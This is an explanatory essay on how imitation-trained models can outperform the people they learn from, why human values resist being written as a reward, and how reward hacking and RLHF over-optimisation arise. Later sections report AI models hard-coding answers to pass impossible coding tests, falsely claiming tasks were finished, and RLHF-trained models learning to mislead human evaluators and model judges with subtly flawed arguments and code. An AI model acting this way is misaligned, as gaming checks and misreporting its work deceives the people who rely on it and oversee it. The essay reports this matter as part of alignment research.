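Larger networks can play better. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) presents an imitator with 210 million parameters, trained on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or higher. It scores 1837 against Stockfish, but that scale doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings, so we can't tell from the score whether the imitator beats the players it learned from. Badanin also mentions a network of 270 million parameters that plays at 2895 on Lichess without searching ahead. That network had a much stronger teacher, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations of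 moves instead of from human games. Badanin writes that engines that search remain far stronger than any model that doesn't.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Majority voting is one of several ways a model can outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and test each in an invented world. They took the structure of a real database of facts and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and often some false ones, then wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested it on completing sentences such as "The capital of X is".

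**Skill denoising** is the voting effect from the chess experiment. It requires the experts to write about the same things and make different mistakes. In the hardest version, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 experts, the model got over 80% of the facts right when it always chose its most probable answer. About 20 experts know any given fact, and the other 80 give many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

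**Skill selection** works even if most people are wrong in the same way, as long as those who know a subject write most of the text about it. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are always right in their own field and right 10% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 55%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that copies this text at a temperature of 1, without any voting, will score 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 10% = 91%. The earlier proof that sampling can't beat the best expert doesn't apply because it assumed that all the experts were equally likely to write about everything.

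For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

where *r* is an expert's reward on a question and *g* is that expert's share of the text about it. Put simply, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

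Real writers don't always keep to what they know. Cunningham points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the most talkative people may be the least accurate. A model that copies them could be less accurate than an average person.

A developer who knows which demonstrations came from which person can try to work out who is good at what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without any scores or rankings of the demonstrations. Their method assumes that demonstrator *i* in situation *s* follows the ideal policy π* with a skill ρ between 0 and 1, and otherwise acts at random:

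πᵢ(*a* | *s*) = ρ π*(*a* | *s*) + (1 − ρ)/(number of possible actions)

The algorithm estimates the demonstrators' skills and the ideal policy together, by finding the values that best explain their actions. On robot control, simple grid worlds and chess endgames, it did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. The resulting policy can outperform the best demonstrator. But the formula treats all mistakes as random, so if most of the demonstrators share a bad habit, the algorithm is likely to count it as skill.

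**Skill generalization** concerns questions that none of the experts can answer. Suppose one expert knows that a certain singer was born in Velmar and another knows that Velmar's capital is Tor. Neither can name the capital of the singer's home country, but a model that has learned from both might. To teach the model to combine facts, the researchers added to its training data up to 80,000 two-step facts that single experts did know. The model then answered 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a baseline that used statistical shortcuts. Rephrasing the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

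Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering. As Abreu and colleagues note, this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is something that some expert knows. Writing out steps may also be the most likely way for language models to produce new knowledge in practice, since many useful discoveries combine facts that different people already know. But the experiment tested only chains of two facts, and a research problem may need hundreds.

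### Answers that nobody had

Cunningham distinguishes two ways a model can outperform people. It can be better than the best person overall, or it can be better on each question than whoever answers that question best. He argues that imitation can easily achieve the first by reducing noise and combining expertise. The second is harder, because removing noise isn't enough if someone already has the right answer. A model can achieve it by generalizing, or by learning a pattern in the data that people have missed.

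*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that training on human data needn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting what people write requires understanding the world they write about. Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that planets move in ellipses. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry would benefit from discovering the ellipses, even though Brahe never did.

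The argument is right that human records can contain more than the people who wrote them knew. But copying measurements is different from copying opinions. Cunningham imagines asking a model "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" and separately having it continue a log of observations of Venus. If the model has found a pattern that astronomers missed, it should still answer the question as an astronomer would, and use the better pattern only in the log. The right answers in the log come from the planet's actual position, as AlphaFold's came from laboratory measurements.

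In 2023, Cunningham looked for clear cases of language models outperforming people through this sort of pattern-finding and found none. One difficulty was that many benchmarks treat human answers as correct, so a model that surpassed people would appear to be wrong. Abreu and colleagues exclude what they call "skill discovery" from their framework.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move, as before, but 45% fall for the same trap. A model that samples from the players' moves still plays the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays into the trap every time, so it does worse than the players it learned from.

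As with human judges, adding more people doesn't remove an error that they share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much the share of correct votes varies. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and ρ now stands for the average correlation between them, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

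When the voters are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. With any positive correlation, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as an equivalent number of independent voters, which is at most 1/ρ for a correlated committee of any size. At a correlation of 0.2, a million voters are worth no more than five independent ones.

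Testing transcendence directly on a large language model would require knowing how well the millions of people who wrote its training text would have done on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training data. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from votes among models, where researchers can measure how well each voting model performs.

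The models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) often made the same mistakes. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

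*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much a vote could help at most. If models are right 80% of the time and their errors are as correlated as those the researchers measured between models from different developers, even an unlimited number of voters would only reduce the error rate from 20% to between 4% and 18%. People may make more varied mistakes than language models, which train on similar text, so these figures don't carry over directly to a model that learns from people.

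People still share many errors. A model trained on the physics of the 1870s would have learned from nearly every expert that the luminiferous aether exists, and lowering its temperature would have made it repeat that error more consistently. Similarly, an AI personal assistant trained on the work of a thousand human assistants might forget fewer appointments than any of them, but if they all tend to flatter their clients, it will too.

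Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and say that it offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond human experts. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, welcomes the paper for acknowledging this limit. He sees such models as a way to extract knowledge that a group already has. This view fits denoising and selection well, but generalization less well, because a model that correctly combines two people's facts produces an answer that neither of them had.

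### Rewording the "only route" claim

Models trained by imitation can outperform everyone they learned from, as the chess models did, so reinforcement learning on simple objectives is not the only way to surpass human level. They can also have broader knowledge than any individual, since nobody knows as much about law, cryptography and Dostoevsky as a model trained on the writings of specialists in all three.

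The claim that imitation alone can't outperform the people imitated holds up better for a single skill at the highest level. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of voting had already disappeared at the level of an average player, and none of their models came close to the best humans. AlphaGo Zero surpassed both the best humans and its imitation-trained counterpart by trying moves that people hadn't played and finding out whether those moves led to wins.

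A model trained only to imitate people can outperform every one of them by pooling what they know, if their mistakes differ or if the people who know a subject write the most about it. Reinforcement learning with an exact score has a better record than imitation of finding skills that none of those people had.

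## Why can human values not be written down as an objective?

AlphaGo Zero's approach to Go can't yet be applied to people's lives, because it would require a written score that expresses what people want. Such a score may well exist, but so far nobody has been able to write it down.

### Could a score express what people want?

The **reward hypothesis**, which Sutton has long championed, holds that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, over time. A weak version is easy to defend. If each action that fits the desired behaviour gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0, the desired behaviour earns the most. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) credit Leike and colleagues with establishing that every desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function.

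But people also care about how the other options rank, and rewards for single steps can't express every ranking. Suppose a client wants two letters to match in tone, and doesn't mind whether both are formal or both informal. The assistant gets a score for each letter on its own, and the two scores are added. Together, the two matching pairs use the same four scores as the two mixed pairs, so the average total is the same for both kinds of pair. If both matching pairs get the top total, both mixed pairs must get it too, so the scores can't express the client's preference for matching letters.

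Skalse and colleagues analyzed a tiny world with two situations and two possible actions in each. It allows four policies that involve no chance. These can be ranked from worst to best in 24 ways, but only 12 of those rankings can come from this kind of step-by-step reward function.

A reward that depends on the whole history can reflect how the second letter compares with the first, which solves the client's problem. Other critics doubt that everything people value fits on one scale. They might ask how large a promotion is worth a month with a dying parent. Defenders can reply that people make such choices, and that anyone who can rank a list of outcomes consistently can also assign them numbers.

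None of this helps a developer much, because writing a function that gives a reward of 1 for the right action requires knowing the right action in every situation. Nobody knows this for an assistant that is better than any human.

### Obstacles to writing it down

People care about many things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists four for a system that recommends posts to users: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A realistic list would be far longer, and no one knows how to complete it. AI safety researchers call this the **complexity of values**.

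A complete list wouldn't be enough either, because the importance of each item depends on the context. A good assistant doesn't interrupt a client's meeting unless the school calls about a sick child, and even then not if the other parent is already on the way. If twenty such facts could matter, each true or false, they can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰).

Lawyers and economists face a similar problem because no contract covers every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues by analogy that gaps in a machine's reward are fundamental, not merely the result of poor engineering. An employment contract works despite its gaps because the employee has a sense of what the community regards as wrong. A secretary doesn't need a clause that forbids forging the client's signature. A program that maximises a written score lacks that sense unless someone finds a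 way to build it in.

People also disagree, and adding up their preferences doesn't always produce a usable objective. Imagine a family choosing a holiday:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sea | City | Mountains |
| Ben | City | Mountains | Sea |
| Cleo | Mountains | Sea | City |

Two of the three people prefer the sea to the city, two prefer the city to the mountains, and two prefer the mountains to the sea. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because the sea would have to score higher than the city, the city higher than the mountains, and the mountains higher than the sea. The developer can still pick some other rule for combining preferences, but the choice of rule determines how much each person's wishes count, and people disagree about that too.

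A single person can be just as inconsistent. Someone who asks in the evening to be woken at six may want to keep sleeping when six comes. More seriously, someone's considered views about how to live may depend on which persuasive argument they heard first. Whoever writes the objective has to choose which version of the person it should serve. Disagreement rules out a single formula that everyone would accept as a statement of their values. Some objectives can still be useful, because almost everyone considers certain changes good, such as curing a painful disease.

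Many consequences come too late to train on. A school's effect on a child may not be clear for twenty years, and the parents never find out how the child would have done at another school. A developer therefore has to train on an early sign of the outcome, such as exam marks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has usually corrected its mistakes by testing and revising hypotheses, which works well in physics but less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Personal advice is about as hard to verify as psychology, or harder.

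Finally, a program has to compute the score, and "make the client's life go well" doesn't specify a computation. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, advertising revenue is simple to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. A developer under pressure will tend to include advertising revenue and leave out community well-being. Training a reward model or inferring values from behaviour avoids writing the score by hand, but the result is another proxy.

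### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. The general version, known as **Goodhart's law**, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. In AI, a program meant to race a boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead.

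Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one way this happens. They describe the world by *L* attributes, and the person's utility *U* increases with each of them. A state of the world *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also increases with every attribute, so once the world reaches this limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The machine is given a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that proxy.

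Suppose a company has a budget of 100 to divide between the speed of its app and its users' privacy. The true value is

*U* = √speed + √privacy

so the first units spent on either are worth more than later ones. The proxy counts only speed, and the company starts with 20 on speed and 80 on privacy.

| Speed (the proxy) | Privacy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
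| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The proxy and the true value rise together at first because the company had been devoting too little to speed. A developer who tested the system only up to 50 would conclude that the proxy works. Past 50, the proxy keeps rising, but each further gain in speed is worth less than the privacy lost to get it, and by 80 the true value is back where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if such a process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if any privacy were left, the machine could still raise the proxy by giving up a little privacy and using the freed budget to increase speed, so the process would not have settled down yet.

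This needn't be a disaster. In the table the loss stops at 10, because spending on privacy can't fall below zero. The second theorem concerns cases where the omitted attribute can fall much further. Suppose the company can also sell its users' data and spend the proceeds on faster servers, which counts as negative spending on privacy. Square roots don't work for negative numbers, so take a different true value with the same diminishing returns:

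*U* = −e^(−speed/50) − e^(−privacy/50)

The starting point of 20 and 80 is now worth −0.87, and an even split is worth −0.74. With 200 on speed and −100 on privacy, the value is −7.4. With 300 and −200, it is −54.6. Selling enough data will push the value below any given number, while the proxy rises steadily.

The theorem gives the exact condition for this. For every level of utility *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If that holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, then fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level. Clever optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the theorem covers every path by which the machine might maximise the proxy.

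The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear how often its assumptions hold in practice. It assumes that the attributes compete for something scarce, which they sometimes don't, as when simpler code is also faster. It also assumes that the machine pushes the proxy to its limit. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was mostly positive but included a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Experiments suggest that the problem is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and trained systems on them. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, appeared in five of the nine.

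### When is a proxy impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues asked what a proxy would have to be like for there to be no way of gaming it. Let *J*₁(π) be the true value that a policy π can expect and *J*₂(π) its expected score on the proxy. The pair is **hackable** if there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would raise the score and make things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

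Skalse and colleagues prove that leaving a few details out of the true reward does not produce an unhackable proxy when the system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random. An unhackable proxy must then rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so treats all policies as equally good. A constant proxy gives the system nothing to learn from, and a proxy with exactly the right ranking is as hard to write as the true reward.

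An example shows why the condition is so demanding. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best and worst possible policies, and both are scaled from 0 to 10. Suppose also that some other policy is truly worth 7 but scores only 4 on the proxy. An assistant that chooses at random at the start, following the best policy with probability 55% and the worst with probability 45%, has an expected value of 5.5 on both scales. This mixture is worse than the other policy under the true reward but better under the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. The same argument works for any policy whose two scores differ, however slightly, because some mixture always has a value between them.

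This version requires a policy that can make one random choice and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that choose afresh in each situation. They also show that the result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness.

The result changes if the system has only a finite list of policies. In that case, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms.

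| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) to the kitchen (worth 3) |

Even here, raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 makes a safe proxy unsafe. The developer would have to know the true values fairly well to tell which case applied, and would then have less need for a proxy.

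If this is right, a reward for a narrow task is almost always hackable when the true reward is everything people care about. But "hackable" means only that some switch from one policy to another would raise the task reward and lower the true one, and training may never find that switch. The definition also counts harmless cases. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on a dishwashing reward and do a lot of good, so the reward is technically hackable, but nobody worries that a robot will stumble on that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that imperfect proxies are safe, but it doesn't imply that any particular proxy will fail.

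### Cheating on coding tests

Software tests are among the closest checks developers have outside games and formal proof. A task might ask for a program that sorts any list of numbers, with tests that try it on only three lists. A model can pass by writing code that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. Anthropic's system card of May 2025, a report on a model's testing, calls this hard-coding (quoted by Taucher, 2025, in a forum for Lean users). It also describes special-casing, where the solution is too narrow to work beyond the tests.

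Such cheating is hard to count on ordinary tasks, because a program that passes the tests may be a real solution. Developers therefore also use tasks that can't be solved without cheating. The right response is to say that the task can't be done, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates of cheating. The second figure in each pair comes from runs in which the prompt told the model not to cheat.

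| Model | Impossible coding problems | Impossible tasks on a computer screen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%, then 37.5% | 24.0%, then 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, then 20.0% | 13.3%, then 3.8% |

With the instruction, Mythos Preview cheated on code about half as often, but still in one case in five. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

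Bowkis and colleagues cite two more figures from developers' own reports in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which company's model is more honest. None of the rates can be taken as the rate on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists and is often the easiest way to pass.

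Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, looked for the effect by running models on standard benchmarks in the usual test setup and again in a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting passed 91.2% of the tests in the usual setup and 82.0% in the stricter one. Cursor found larger gaps in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones, though OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same increase. Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but it reports that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where the score "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes".

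A stronger model may cheat less on impossible tasks but still gain more from any loophole it finds. Developers are now doing more to detect both behaviors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company has widened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks, but that this testing still has limits.

### Good-enough objectives and limited optimisation

The natural reply is that an objective doesn't have to be perfect. In the budget example, a proxy that ignored privacy still helped for a while. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

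*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition of hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. If the base policy is the 20/80 split, going to 70/30 isn't hacking, because the true value is still 13.8, but going to 100/0 is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable. This condition is much easier to meet than Skalse and colleagues'. But if the base policy is an ordinary human assistant, it guarantees only that the machine won't do worse, which is of little use to someone who wants to outperform people.

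Developers can also limit how hard the system optimises, most simply by stopping early. Stopping at 30/70 gives a true value of 13.8, which is a bit more than half of the possible gain. Stopping at 90/10 gives 12.6, which is worse than not optimising at all. The score alone doesn't show where the true value peaks, so a cautious developer has to stop well before that point and lose some of the benefit.

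Another way is to forbid side effects by requiring the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain. But with privacy fixed at 80 and the whole budget already spent, speed can't rise above 20, so the machine achieves nothing. The rule also requires a list of the unmentioned attributes, which nobody could write.

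A better option in their model is to keep changing the proxy. At each check, the person names the attributes for which a small change would affect the true value most. At a 20/80 split, one more unit of speed adds about 0.11 to the true value and one less unit of privacy subtracts about 0.06, so the person names speed. At 50/50 the two amounts are equal, and the person stops the machine at the best possible split. This works only if the person can tell which attributes matter most at every stage. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, let them change its objective, and never waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only plan guaranteed to do no harm is to switch it off at once. A very fast system would have to slow down a lot to meet these conditions.

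Skalse and colleagues also list **quantilizers** among the alternatives to ordinary reward maximisation. A quantilizer takes the options a base policy might produce, keeps the top fraction *q* by proxy score, and picks one at random. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy. Suppose one in 10,000 of a human assistant's drafts would do serious harm. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would choose a harmful draft at most one time in 100, even if the harmful drafts had the highest proxy scores.

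The same limit applies to brilliant choices. AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at about one in 10,000. A quantilizer that chose from the top 1% of human moves would have had at most a one in 100 chance of playing it.

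## What happens when human approval is the reward?

Nobody has a formula for a good condolence letter, but most readers can say which of two letters is better. **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call it the most popular method for training language models after their initial training on human text. A system trained this way learns to earn approval, which people sometimes give to bad work.

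### From comparisons to a policy

The developer starts with a model that already imitates good answers, the starting policy π₀. It writes several answers to each of many requests, and people mark the better answer in each pair.

These choices train the reward model. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the score *r̂*, instead of the next word. The **Bradley–Terry model** turns the scores of two answers into a predicted choice:

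P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r̂*(A) − *r̂*(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The loss for each pair is −log of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. Training changes the two scores more in the second case.

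The policy π then trains by RL to maximise

E[*r̂*] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes the new policy π for drifting from the starting model π₀. It measures drift by the **KL divergence**, which is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the new policy gives. A policy that always gave one answer that π₀ gives one time in a thousand would have a KL of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The constant λ sets how heavily drift is penalized.

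Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the known solution to this problem. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*r̂*(*y*)/λ)

Suppose π₀ writes three kinds of condolence letter. About 90% are ordinary, and the reward model's score and the true value are both 0. Another 10% are good, and both are 2. One in 10,000 invents a touching memory of the dead person. The reward model scores that letter 5, but its true value is −5 because the family will find out.

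| Price of drift (λ) | Ordinary | Good | Invented memory | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 5.0 | −5.0 |

If the demonstrators wrote a good letter one time in ten, the policy at λ = 1 clearly outperforms them. The raters only had to recognise good letters, not write them. At lower values of λ, the policy finds the letter that the reward model scored too highly. That mistake hardly affected the average when the letter appeared one time in 10,000, but optimisation makes the letter common.

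As in RL with exact scores, answers that the starting model almost never gives are hard to reach. Developers can get further by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeating the training.

### How far can a developer push a reward model?

Filling this table with real data would take a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

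They did this with RL and with a simpler method called **best-of-*n***, in which the policy writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 6, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, they found that these curves fitted the gold score *R*:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- RL: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

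α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both curves rise, peak and fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

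Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, perhaps because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The drift penalty didn't change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

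Ordinary noise in the ratings doesn't explain the fall. If the score were the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected true gain would be a fixed share of the predicted gain:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, only half of the predicted gain would be real, but more optimisation would still help. A falling gold score, which is an example of Goodhart's law with a learned proxy, implies another kind of error. For example, the reward model may be badly wrong about the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

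Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's RL formula fitted these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

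Gao's team found no clean rule for how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the limit on KL, and *p* the share of all answers that suit a given request, then

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

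The second limit follows from the number of answers compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the request. The comparisons give no information about answers outside that set. So even a policy given the exact reward of every answer in the set could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of *N* normal draws grows only as fast as √(2 log *N*).

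They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Raising the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 increases √log *M* by only 40%, and the best gold score closely followed √log *M* (*R*² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noiseless labels). For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

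Under this rule, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can justify raising the KL limit by only about 2.3. The theory probably understates what a good reward model can do, because it treats answers as independent, while a real reward model can learn from one letter what makes another good. The experiments did not use human preferences or run RL on a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave both to future work.

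### Convincing without being correct

In these experiments the gold model was right by definition, but human raters can be wrong, so a policy may fool them as well as the reward model. Wen and colleagues tested for this by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, whether people think it is correct, and the reward used in training.

One task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

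| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

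Correctness barely changed in any of the three rows. In the middle row, people choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. The trained models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead. One detector had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these answers.

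The results for questions are more informative than those for programs, where rewarding the model for passing two easy tests encouraged partial solutions. The time limits also matter, since few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. With an hour and a search function, the evaluators might have caught most of the errors. But large-scale rating is usually quick, so the conditions were fairly realistic. The models are small by the standards of 2026. A stronger model might mislead evaluators less, because more of its answers would be correct, or more, because its arguments for wrong answers would be more convincing.

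The same problem can arise when a model replaces the human raters. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of ways to train reasoning models with less human supervision, describe a 2026 result by Zhou. A policy trained against a model judge that had no reference answer could learn to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. The same answers fooled judges from other model families, so checking answers with another company's model may not help much.

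### Rubrics, principles and self-marking

A bare preference doesn't include the reasons behind it, so the reward model has to infer them. A **rubric** states them in advance. For the condolence letter, it might give 2 points for naming the person who died, 3 for recalling a specific memory, 1 for avoiding advice and 1 for staying under 200 words. A program can count the words, and a model judge scores the rest. A letter that meets every criterion except avoiding advice earns 6/7, or 0.86, which RL can use as a reward just as it would a test result.

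A large training run needs a rubric for every request, so developers have models write them, either from expert answers or by comparing good and bad responses and listing the differences. Baichuan-M2, a medical system that Yang and colleagues describe, pairs a rubric-writing model with a simulated patient so that it can grade a whole consultation.

Written principles are more general than rubrics. A developer might write "prefer the more honest reply" and ask a model which of two replies fits the principle better. The model's choices can train a reward model, as human choices do, or serve as the reward directly. People then write a page of principles instead of making many thousands of comparisons.

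These methods make the standard easier to inspect, but a policy can still exploit whatever the standard leaves out. For example, the invented memory in the condolence letter would earn all 3 points for a specific memory. Model judges are also biased towards longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing. Researchers have found judges that rewarded responses containing only punctuation or a stock phrase that usually opens reasoning. Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

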